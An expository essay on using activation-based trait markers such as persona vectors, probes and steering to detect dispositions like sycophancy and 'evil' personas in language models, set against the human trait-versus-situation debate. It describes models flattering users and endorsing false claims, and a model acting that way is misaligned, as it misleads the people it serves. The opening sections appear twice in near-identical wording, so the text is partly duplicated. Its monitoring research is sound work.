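# Internal Activation Measures as Markers of AI Traits Across Situations

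## Traits, situations and what activations can show

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about much more than the next word. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, search activations for signs, or "trait markers", of dispositions such as a leaning towards flattery (sycophancy), deception or playing a villain. Developers hope a good marker could expose a bad disposition that ordinary testing misses. The best-known kind, the persona vector, comes from a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. The method has spread quickly since, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits.

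It is less clear what a "disposition" would be in a model. Suppose a user shows a model her business plan, says she has just quit her job to pursue it and badly needs encouragement, and the model calls the plan brilliant. Another user then tells the same model that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model corrects him. It is unclear whether this model should be called sycophantic.

Real models behave unevenly in this way. *SyPS* (2026) varied the social cues around a request, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. It concluded that sycophancy is partly a matter of how a model responds to those cues, so a test with a single neutral prompt may understate the risk. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared replies without context to replies that followed earlier interactions or drew on a memory profile of the user. Models tended to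 agree with the user more when they had context, though models differed.

The two chatbot replies have several possible explanations. The model may have a general tendency to please people, but the factual error was too clear-cut to bring it out. The business user's plea may fully explain the effusive reply, in which case almost any model would have responded that way. Or praising a person and endorsing a false claim may be unrelated habits that happen to share a name in English. The two replies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Activations add evidence, because a researcher can check whether the same internal quantity rises in both conversations, including the one where the model corrected the user.

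### How researchers read a disposition from activations

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer (a stage of its computation) for one token (a word or piece of a word). In most trait studies, the numbers come from the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a simple example can use an invented model with two. Suppose its activation during one reply is (3, 1).

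A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text or behavior varies. If the toy model's activations average (5, 2) on flattering replies and (1, −1) on plain ones, subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), which points from plain towards flattering. This is called a difference-in-means direction. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction computed from replies to contrasting prompts, which are written from a description of a character trait.

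The marker score measures how far an activation points along the marker, usually by projection. The marker direction is scaled to length one, here (0.8, 0.6), then multiplied entry by entry with the activation, and the products are added. The reply at (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. Plain replies average 0.2 and flattering ones 5.2, so this reply is slightly closer to the flattering average. Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of length. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The toy direction (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (3, 4) and 0 with (−3, 4).

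A linear probe is a classifier trained on labeled activations to tell two classes apart. Given 1,000 replies that people have sorted into flattering and plain, it learns one weight for each entry in the activation vector. It might then give a new reply a 60% chance of being flattering. The weights also form a direction, but because training sets them to separate the classes, that direction may not match the difference between the classes' mean activations.

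Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn, without any trait labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active parts, called features, out of tens of thousands. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for personality features in an open model of 8 billion parameters. For each trait they used 500 pairs of short reactions. The two reactions in a pair shared a situation, but one showed the trait and the other showed its opposite. One feature was active on 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and on 31 of the 500 opposite ones.

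AUROC can be used to evaluate any of these scores. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the score is simply whether the conscientiousness feature was active, and ties count as half, the figures above give an AUROC of about 0.82. In the same study, the agreeableness feature was active on 202 agreeable reactions and 45 disagreeable ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. Both values are probably too high, because the study used the same pairs to find the features.

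Steering adds or subtracts a direction during generation to see whether the model's behavior changes, while the other methods only observe the model. In the toy model, adding twice the unit direction moves the activation from (3, 1) to (4.6, 2.2) and raises the marker score from 3 to 5. When Zhang and colleagues steered an extraversion feature up, the share of extraverted choices on a set of advice questions rose from 0.45 to 0.66, and steering it down lowered the share to 0.40. These changes are evidence that the feature affects behavior, which a high AUROC is not, but steering can also make responses incoherent. In the same experiment, steering with a difference-in-means direction for neuroticism raised the share of neurotic choices from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14% of the responses were coherent enough to count.

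### The quarrel over human traits

Personality psychologists have long faced a version of the chatbot puzzle. Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that different situations can rouse the same tendency but produce different words, tones or actions. He called this functional equivalence. For example, an agreeable person comforts a friend in one setting and accepts a compromise in another, and both acts serve the same function. On this view, a chatbot that praises a weak plan and endorses a false claim could well be expressing the same trait both times.

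The idea is appealing, but if any two acts can count as expressions of one tendency, no observation can show that the tendency is missing. Allport needed independent evidence of the tendency, and psychologists mostly had behavior and questionnaires to go on. He also did not think that traits override circumstances. *If Gordon Allport was right* reads him as holding that personality depends on the situation, and reports that people answer a standard personality inventory less consistently on items that imply a situation than on items that do not.

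Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off a crisis in the study of personality traits. Reviewing the research, Mischel found that correlations between trait measures and behavior, or between behavior in one situation and behavior in another, rarely exceeded .30 or .40, and concluded that broad traits explained people's behavior poorly. The classic example is a study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren, summarized in *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a legal article on character. Children who readily inflated their written test scores when they had the chance did not reliably cheat on a puzzle, so one instance of cheating did little to predict another.

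Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the problem was relying on single acts, which reflect mood, luck and many other features of the moment. Averaging a person's behavior over many occasions tends to cancel these influences, leaving whatever is stable. Epstein showed for several kinds of response that reliability rises with the number of occasions.

*Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) provides evidence for both sides. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that went off at two random times a day, and at each alarm they rated their feelings and noted what they were doing. When ratings were averaged over many occasions, students who felt happiest in company also tended to feel happiest alone. The correlation was .58, or .72 after a correction for unreliable measurement. Between one random moment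 in company and one random moment alone, the correlation was only .10, with the same correction.

The same people and the same feelings produced both figures, because averaging can turn a weak correlation between single occasions into a strong one. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that if single occasions correlate at r, averages over k occasions correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .10 and k = 22, roughly the number of occasions each student spent in each kind of situation, the result is .71. Diener and Larsen also concluded that high correlations between averages do not make personality any better at explaining a particular response, and that they make studies hard to compare, since the size of a correlation now depends on how many occasions went into it. Some responses stayed inconsistent even after averaging. How sociable the students felt in company barely correlated with how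 sociable they felt alone (.10), whereas satisfaction with life correlated at .92.

A trait marker could be good enough for an audit of whether a new model flatters more than the old one, yet nearly useless as an alarm to stop one bad reply. The audit can rely on averages, but for the alarm to work, the marker has to track behavior on a single occasion.

David Funder moved the debate away from whether traits or situations matter more. He and Daniel Ozer converted the effects of famous situational experiments into correlations and got figures around .40, about the size that had been taken as evidence against traits. Later he proposed treating persons, situations and behaviors as a triad in which each can be understood only through the other two. Interrupting someone is rude at a funeral and friendly in a noisy kitchen, so the act alone does not identify the trait. Whole Trait Theory, which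 also grew out of the debate, treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander et al., 2026) describes a state as having the same content as the corresponding trait over a shorter time. A shy person can have a talkative evening, and in studies that sample people's days, most of the variation in such states is within individuals.

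### What would count as a trait in a model

Behavioral tests have already extended the debate to language models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) observes that many moral benchmarks assume a model has stable values or character traits, the same assumption situationists attacked in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined dozens of models with questionnaires and decision tasks and traced much of their seeming personality to the instruments. I don't think looking inside the model avoids these problems, at least not automatically.

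## Traits, situations and what activations can show

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about much more than the next word. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, look in the activations for signs of a model's dispositions, such as a tendency towards flattery (sycophancy), deception or playing a villain. These signs can be called trait markers. Developers hope that a good marker could expose a bad disposition that ordinary testing misses. The best-known kind, the persona vector, comes from a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Other researchers have since used persona vectors, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies them to 53 traits.

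It is less clear what a "disposition" would be in a model. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her business plan and says she has just quit her job over it and badly needs encouragement, and the model calls the plan brilliant. Another user then tells the same model that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model corrects him. It is unclear whether these responses make the model sycophantic.

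Sycophancy in real models varies with the situation. *SyPS* (2026) varied the social cues around a request and concluded that sycophancy lies partly in how a model responds to those cues. Real users express confidence, distress or a wish for validation, so a test with a single neutral prompt may understate the risk. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared replies without context to replies that followed earlier interactions or drew on a memory profile of the user. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had context, though models differed.

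Several explanations fit the two chatbot replies. The model may have a general tendency to please people, which a plain factual error was too clear-cut to bring out. The business user's plea may fully explain the effusive praise, in which case almost any model would have responded the same way. Or praising a person and endorsing a false claim may be unrelated habits that share a name. The two outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Activations add evidence because a researcher can check whether the same internal quantity rises in both conversations, including the one where the model corrected the user.

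### How researchers read a disposition from activations

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer (one stage of its computation) for one token (a word or piece of a word). Most trait studies take these numbers from the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an invented model has only two and its activation during one reply is (3, 1).

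A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text or behavior varies. If the toy model's activations average (5, 2) on flattering replies and (1, −1) on plain ones, subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives (4, 3), which points from plain towards flattering. This is called a difference-in-means direction. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction computed from replies to contrasting prompts, which are written from a description of a character trait.

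The marker score measures how strongly an activation points along the marker, usually by projection. Projection scales the marker direction to length one, here (0.8, 0.6), multiplies it entry by entry with the activation, and adds the products. The reply at (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. Plain replies average 0.2 and flattering ones 5.2, so this reply is slightly closer to the flattering average.

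Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (3, 4) and 0 with (−3, 4).

A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell two classes apart from labeled activations. Given 1,000 replies that people have sorted into flattering and plain, it learns one weight for each number in the activations, and might then give a new reply a 60% chance of being flattering. The weights also form a direction, trained to separate the classes, that may not match the difference between their mean activations.

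A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without any trait labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for personality features in an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each trait they used 500 pairs of short reactions. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, but one showed the trait and the other its opposite. One feature was active on 347 of the conscientious reactions and only 31 of the opposite ones.

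AUROC can evaluate any of these kinds of score. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the score is only whether the conscientiousness feature was active, and ties count as half, the figures above give an AUROC of about 0.82. The agreeableness feature in the same study was active on 202 agreeable reactions and 45 disagreeable ones, which gives 0.66. Both values are probably too high, because the same pairs were used to find the features.

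Steering adds or subtracts a direction during generation to see whether behavior changes, whereas the other methods only observe the model. In the toy model, adding twice the unit direction moves (3, 1) to (4.6, 2.2) and raises the marker score from 3 to 5. When Zhang and colleagues steered an extraversion feature, the share of extraverted choices on a set of advice questions rose from 0.45 to 0.66, and it fell to 0.40 when they reversed the sign. This is evidence that the feature affects behavior, which a high AUROC does not provide. Steering can also make the model incoherent. In the same experiment, a difference-in-means direction for neuroticism raised the neurotic share from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14% of the responses were coherent enough to count.

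### The quarrel over human traits

The chatbot puzzle is an old one in personality psychology. Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that different situations can trigger the same tendency but produce different words, tones or actions, an idea called functional equivalence. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one setting and accept a compromise in another, and these different acts serve a common function. On this view, a chatbot that praises a weak plan and endorses a false claim could well be showing the same trait in both cases.

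The idea is attractive but risks being untestable. If any two acts can count as expressions of one tendency, no observation can show that the tendency is missing. Allport needed an independent way to measure the tendency, but psychologists mostly had only behavior and questionnaires. He also did not think that traits override circumstances. *If Gordon Allport was right* interprets him as holding that personality depends on the situation, and reports that people answer a standard personality inventory less consistently on items that imply a situation than on items that don't.

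Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* turned the difficulty into a crisis by reporting that correlations between trait measures and behavior, or between behavior in different situations, rarely exceeded .30 or .40. Mischel concluded that broad traits explain behavior poorly. The classic illustration is a study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren, summarized in *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a legal article on character. Children who readily inflated their written test scores when they had the chance did not reliably cheat on a puzzle.

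Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that behavior looks inconsistent because researchers look at single acts, which reflect mood, luck and many other features of the moment. These influences tend to cancel when a person's behavior is averaged over many occasions, leaving whatever is stable. Epstein showed that reliability rises with the number of occasions for several kinds of response.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, report results that support both sides. They gave 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and at each alarm the students rated their feelings and noted what they were doing. When averaged over many occasions, students' happiness in company correlated .58 with their happiness alone, or .72 after a correction for unreliable measurement. For a single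 random moment in each setting, the corrected estimate fell to .10.

The same people and the same feelings produced both figures, and the Spearman-Brown formula explains the difference. If single occasions correlate at r, averages over k occasions correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .10 and k = 22, roughly the number of occasions each student spent in each kind of situation, the result is .71. A weak correlation between single occasions can therefore become a strong one between averages without any change in the people. Diener and Larsen also concluded that high correlations between averages do not make personality any better at explaining a particular response, and that they make studies hard to compare, since the size of a correlation depends on how many occasions were averaged. Some responses stayed inconsistent even after averaging. How sociable the students felt in company barely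 correlated with how sociable they felt alone (.10), whereas satisfaction with life correlated at .92.

A trait marker meant to stop individual bad replies has to track behavior on single occasions. An audit of whether a new model flatters more than the old one can rely on averages, so a marker could be good enough for the audit but nearly useless for catching a particular bad reply.

David Funder moved the debate away from whether traits or situations matter more. He and Daniel Ozer converted the effects of famous situational experiments into correlations and got figures around .40, about the size that critics had taken as evidence against traits. He later proposed treating persons, situations and behaviors as a triad in which each can be understood only through the other two. Interrupting someone is rude at a funeral but friendly in a noisy kitchen, so the act alone does not identify the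 trait. Whole Trait Theory, which also came out of the debate, treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) describes a state as having the same content as the corresponding trait but lasting a shorter time. A shy person can have a talkative evening, and in studies that sample people's days, most of the variation in such states is within individuals.

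### What would count as a trait in a model

The debate has already reached language models through behavioral tests. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) observes that many moral benchmarks assume a model has stable values or character traits, an assumption that situationists attacked in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested dozens of models with questionnaires and decision tasks, and concluded that the profiles came mostly from how they were measured. Measures of internal activations face the same problem because of how markers are usually built.

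*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behavior as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. A human trait in the ordinary sense is a difference in τ between people. Calling Anna sociable means that, over many situations, she is more sociable than most. Most marker studies take one model, prompt it to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the second measurement from the first. For two prompts X₁ and X₂, the difference is s(X₁) − s(X₂) plus noise, because τ is the same in both measurements and cancels. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the noise but does not recover τ.

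So the direction captures how this one model changes from prompt to prompt, which is closer to what psychologists call a state than to a trait. Similarly, scanning one person's brain on good days and bad days might yield an excellent marker of cheerfulness without showing whether she is a cheerful person.

Zhang and colleagues, who explicitly borrow Funder's triad, run into this limit because their "person" is an internal representation inside a single model, with no second model to compare it to. They do show that one feature can push a model's choices in the same direction across varied situations not used to find the feature, which is a fair approximation of functional equivalence. But their trait score involves some of Epstein's averaging. It is a single proportion over all the situations, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.66 could come from a modest push everywhere or a large push in a few kinds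 of situation.

A marker can still provide evidence about traits themselves if researchers compare its average level between models. They can run the same neutral prompts through a model before and after further training and check whether its average score has changed. Comparing separately trained models is harder because each has its own internal coordinates, so a score of 3 in one has no fixed meaning in another.

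The other option is to treat the response pattern s as the trait. A model's weights normally stay fixed between conversations, so the way it responds to situations is stable even when its behavior varies. "Flatters people in distress, corrects people who flatly state a falsehood" may be an accurate and lasting description of the invented chatbot. Mischel himself moved close to this position in 1995, when he and Yuichi Shoda described personality in terms of stable patterns of variation across situations. Kriegmair's *Machine individuality* (2026) similarly places a model's individuality in the interaction between the individual and the situation. The study compares many models, using statistics from psychology to separate this individuality from habits of response that don't depend on the situation, and finds a coherent fingerprint for each model.

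Persona prompts make it unclear who the "person" is. A developer can tell a model to be extraverted, but the instruction does not produce a stable level of extraversion. *Personas Are Not People* reports that Han and colleagues found one personality prompt had different effects in four conversational settings. One advantage of models over human participants is that a researcher can run the identical prompt a hundred times, with no memory carrying over, and so measure the noise term directly.

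### Three questions that the literature often merges

A claim to have found "the sycophancy direction" can mean any of three things, and each can easily be true without the others. The first is that the marker rises consistently wherever the trait is involved, in essay feedback as much as in medical questions. The second is that the marker score predicts behavior. The third is that the trait's name refers to a single mechanism.

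Consider consistency without prediction, again with an invented marker. Someone builds it by contrasting prompts where the user begs for approval with prompts where the user doesn't. It fires on begging users everywhere, whatever the topic. But it may be tracking the user's plea, and a model with frank habits will score high and then deliver a blunt review. Zhang and colleagues' openness feature hints at a similar gap. After they reworded all the test reactions, the feature was still active on 208 of the 500 open reactions against 113 of the opposite ones, which cleared their threshold. Steering it nonetheless moved the share of open choices hardly at all, from 0.52 to 0.54 in one direction and to just under 0.52 in the other. (Steering tests whether a feature causes behavior. A feature can be a weak lever and still forecast well, and the study did not test forecasting.)

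A probe can just as easily predict behavior in one situation without being consistent across situations. Suppose a probe is trained on quiz questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer, and it predicts whether the model will give in with an AUROC of 0.95. When the same probe is applied to feedback on poems, its AUROC drops to 0.52. The probe was useful on quizzes, but it may have learned only what insistence looks like there.

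A marker can pass both tests and still blend two mechanisms. If praise and agreement run along perpendicular directions a and b, each of length one, a researcher who mixes examples of both in equal parts gets a direction halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Its score rises whenever either behavior is present, so it fires consistently and predicts both. The problem appears in steering. Removing the blended direction from the activations of a reply that contains only praise leaves 0.5a − 0.5b. The praise is only halved, and agreement falls below its normal level, so the model may start contradicting users who are right.

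This may be true of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophancy is not a single behavior. It defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim even though the model knows the right answer, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the user is correct. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesizes three modes of sycophancy, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance.

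Finally, a single mechanism can exist and still predict individual replies poorly. Suppose the chatbot does have one pull towards pleasing people, and it is active in both conversations, but in the Great Wall case the model's training in factual accuracy outweighs it. The marker's high score would then be a false alarm as a forecast of that reply, but it would correctly indicate that the pull exists.

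## Building a trait marker and checking what it tracks

A persona vector captures any reliable difference between the two sets of replies used to build it, including differences that have little to do with the trait. A marker is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replies went into it.

### From a description to a direction

Most researchers follow the pipeline that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced, with small changes. The first step is to write a short description of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, for example, describes a sycophantic model as one that defers too much to users' views, agrees regardless of the evidence and avoids honest pushback. The procedure also needs an opposite trait to subtract. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, set "sycophantic" against "honest". A vector for that pair may partly measure dishonesty,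 and a researcher who chose "blunt" as the opposite would probably get a different sycophancy vector.

Next, another language model writes the text that should draw the trait out, usually five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts) and 40 questions. For empathy, one of Karny and colleagues' prompts asks for compassion and genuine care, and its partner tells the model to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One of the questions asks how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job. The question suits either attitude, so differences between the replies should come from the system prompts. Combining every question with every prompt gives 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 replies per trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use half of the questions to build a vector and the other half to test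 it. This precaution is sensible but limited, since the same model wrote both halves from the same description.

The target model doesn't always show the trait it was prompted to show, so a separate judge model rates every reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Karny and colleagues kept replies to trait prompts that scored above 50 and replies to opposite prompts that scored below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also discards incoherent replies, because it extracts vectors from partly trained models that sometimes produce gibberish. These models haven't learned to follow system prompts, so the study describes a man called Alex who means harm and asks what Alex would do if he found his neighbor's wallet.

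Filtering removes noise, but it also removes examples in which safety training made the model refuse. Karny and colleagues suspect that refusals weakened their vectors for safety-relevant traits, which are the traits developers most want to monitor.

A reply can also pass the judge but show only one version of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the replies used to build their "evil" vector by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil. Sadistic replies became more common early in training, while replies that justified harm by ideals or reacted aggressively to a wounded ego were rare throughout. The vector is therefore a poor marker of harm done for a cause.

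For each reply that passes the filter, the researcher averages the activations at a given layer over all the reply's tokens. This gives one list of numbers per reply, so long replies don't count more than short ones. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two sets of replies.

This produces one vector per layer, and the choice of layer is the least settled step. Karny and colleagues tried every layer on a set of test prompts and kept the one whose scores best matched the intended trait levels. The 53-trait audit looked for the layer where steering raised the trait most, which was usually layer 20 in one model and layer 15 in the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed layers 16 and 20 in advance based on earlier results. No single layer works best everywhere, so researchers have to choose again for each new model, and the best layer for steering may not be the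 best one for reading scores.

The vector comes from activations averaged over whole replies, but Karny and colleagues project the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto it, before the model has written anything. This allows a warning before the first reply, assuming the model's state just before it answers resembles its average state while answering. The scores also varied for reasons unrelated to a chatbot's personality. Shorter system prompts scored higher than longer ones with equivalent content, and scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

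### A friendly pirate

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and a researcher wants a marker for a villainous persona. Replies with the trait average (4, 3) and replies without it average (1, −1). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new reply at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3, so the new reply is slightly closer to the replies without the trait.

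Suppose the first number encodes intent to harm and the second encodes only role-play wording. All the villainous replies came from prompts that told the model to play a part, so both numbers differ between the sets and both contribute to the vector. A children's story told by a friendly pirate might sit at (0, 3), with plenty of role-play wording and no intent to harm. Its score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 is above the midpoint and higher than the score of the reply at (2, 1), which does contain some malice.

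The researcher could fix this by having the opposite prompts also ask for a character, but a kindly one. The averages might then be (4, 3) and (1, 3). Subtracting them gives (3, 0), so the role-play component cancels. The pirate now scores 0, and the mildly malicious reply still scores 2.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a later study of chatbots over longer conversations, divides the projection by the vector's length a second time. On this scale the two averages are always 1 apart (0.96 and −0.04 here), which makes scores easier to compare across traits. But rescaling does not fix the pirate's score, which is 0.48 and still on the wrong side of the midpoint, 0.46.

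### Means, probes and features

Difference-in-means is attractive mainly because it needs only a few hundred replies and no training, and it works for any trait that someone can describe. Linear probes need more data and a training step, as Karny and colleagues point out. The weakness of difference-in-means, as the pirate example shows, is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of replies in proportion to its size.

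A linear probe's performance depends on its training examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, divides the difference along each axis by the variance along that axis, provided the axes vary independently. Suppose that within each set, intent to harm has a variance of 1 and role-play wording has a variance of 16. The classifier's direction is then (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). The pirate scores about 0.25, well below the midpoint of 2.6, because the probe gives little weight to role-play wording.

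But if every villainous reply is theatrical and every other reply is plain, the wording hardly varies within a set. With a variance of 0.25, the direction becomes (3, 16), and the pirate scores 2.9, above the midpoint of 1.4. The trained marker is then worse than plain subtraction. Extraction prompts tend to produce data like this because the instruction to show the trait is present in one whole set and absent from the other. The choice of training prompts also matters a great deal for deception probes.

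Researchers can also train probes on graded labels, whereas subtraction only contrasts two extremes. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then had the model answer ordinary questions in character, averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, and fitted a regression from activations to scores. The questionnaire has ten items per trait on a five-point scale, so a trait can take at most 41 different scores. A regression with thousands of weights can match 41 points perfectly whatever the labels are, so a perfect fit is not evidence that it found the trait. Better evidence comes from new material, where the resulting directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with a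 trait from adjectives that go with its opposite, most sharply in the middle to late layers.

Frising and Balcells also computed, without using the labels, the directions along which activations vary most. These were nearly perpendicular to the directions that predicted trait scores, so looking only for the largest variation between characters would have missed the traits.

Sparse autoencoder features can reveal a distinction that nobody thought to describe. Using them requires training the autoencoder at the chosen layer and searching its features for one that matches the trait, as Zhang and colleagues did with their matched situations. There may be no good match, or several partial ones. Researchers can also use features to analyze another marker by checking which ones its direction points along. A reasonable approach is to start with difference-in-means, move to a probe if there are enough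 varied labels, and use features to find out what either marker tracks.

### Turning the trait up in writing

One simple check is to write system prompts that ask for increasing levels of a trait and see whether the marker score rises with them. Karny and colleagues had a language model write five prompts at each of five levels, then fitted a line between level and score. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, perhaps because a model cannot easily hallucinate on request. All these figures are somewhat inflated, since the same prompts were used to choose the layer. The bias is probably modest, because a single layer was chosen for all the traits.

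Karny and colleagues later got much better results with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 100 prompts per trait spread over ten levels. R² was at least 0.90 for all six of their traits, including sycophancy. As in the earlier study, they chose the layer by R². Three people, one of them an author, rated a sample of 60 prompts with no more information than the judge model would have. Their ratings were on average about one point from the intended level on the ten-point scale, so the written levels do seem to be meaningful. It is less clear why sycophancy improved so much. The larger model may represent it more cleanly, or the newer prompts may be better. They also scored each system prompt on 20 questions, and if the regression used averages of those scores, that alone would have raised R².

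Both studies took the reading before the model replied, so a high R² means that the marker follows the strength of an instruction, but not necessarily the model's behavior. The villain marker from the invented example would pass this test. Suppose prompts from level 1 to level 5 raise the role-play number in even steps from 0 to 3, while intent to harm stays at 0 because the model declines to be malicious. The score then rises in a straight line from 0 to 2.4, and R² is 1.

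In the first of the two studies, 80 people designed chatbots for emotional support and predicted which traits their designs would show. Karny and colleagues concluded that the participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but they compared the predictions with marker scores, not with ratings of what the chatbots wrote. Some of the participants' apparent errors may therefore come from inaccurate marker scores, particularly for a trait like hallucination.

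### Other kinds of text

In the replies used to extract a trait vector, a chatbot always answers a question in a paragraph or two, but a trait should also show up in other kinds of writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this for "evil" by extracting the vector from three kinds of text: descriptions of what a character would do, dialogue, and narration. They steered the model with each vector while it wrote each kind of text, and measured how much the judge's evil rating rose above a baseline of 1 to 2 out of 100.

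| Source of the vector | Rise in descriptions | Rise in dialogue | Rise in narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Every combination of vector and kind of text raised the average rating, and only the dialogue vector's effect on narration was not statistically significant (p = .064). The source of the vector made little difference, with each raising the rating by 10 to 13 points on average. The kind of text the model was writing mattered far more, with average rises of about 22 points in dialogue, 9 in descriptions and 5 in narration. The spread within each combination was larger than the average rise, which suggests that steering made some passages very dark and left most unchanged.

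The experiment tests whether the vector can steer the model, but doesn't test how well it measures the trait. The vector could push narration towards evil and still give high scores to harmless narration, such as a crime novel told from the detective's point of view. To test it as a measure, a researcher would have to score harmless and evil passages of each kind and check that the evil ones always score higher.

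Frising and Balcells' adjective test comes closer because it reads scores from material unlike the questionnaire. But adjectives such as "talkative" and "shy" describe extraversion directly, so a probe that had only learned what text about extraverts looks like would still separate them.

Behavior in new settings is a harder test. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behavioral patterns, such as being organized or taking financial risks. Each scenario offers two sensible courses of action, so the model can't just pick the nicer-sounding one. The researchers built each direction from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, then steered with it in new scenarios where the model advises a user or carries out a task. Without steering, the models chose the target option 21% of the time. Steering toward that option raised this to 83%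 and steering away lowered it to 10%, averaged over seven models and all 20 patterns. The gap between steering toward and away was 80 points when the models decided for themselves and still 67 when they carried out tasks.

### Steering, and what it can hide

Steering is the most direct way to check whether a marker is related to behavior, but the results can mislead. Feng and colleagues steered a model with ten personality vectors and had a judge rate the target trait from 0 to 100. Adding the "nervous" vector at double strength raised the rating from 13 to 97. Adding the "dependable" vector had no effect because the model already scored 93.5, which left little room for an increase. Subtracting it lowered the score to 68.9, so the vector does affect behavior, but a researcher who only added it would have missed this. The "self-interested" rating started at 7.7 and reached only 20.8 at double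 strength, which Feng and colleagues attributed to safety training.

The effect of steering also depends on the task. Frising and Balcells asked a model to choose the five statements that best fitted its persona from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted, and steering shifted its choices. Similar steering had little effect on open-ended writing, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. This may be because a small push can change a forced choice, while many other influences shape free text.

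Steering can appear to work when it has only damaged the model. Liu and colleagues found that steering in some early layers seemed to shift choices greatly, but only because the model had stopped giving readable answers at one end of the scale. They counted an effect only if fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects that met this standard were concentrated around layers 8 to 12. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two other controls, steering with a random vector of the same length and with a vector built from shuffled labels. If the random vector makes replies look just as impolite as the trait vector does, the cause is general disruption.

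A trait vector can produce the expected behavior for the wrong reason. In one of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the model decides what to do with six bags of groceries lying around the kitchen. Without steering, it chose the organized option. Two different vectors for spontaneity both made it leave the groceries in the bags. With one, the model explained that this felt more flexible and suited the way it cooks. With the other, it said it wasn't in the mood to unpack and didn't think it was a big deal. A test that recorded only the choice would have scored the two vectors the same.

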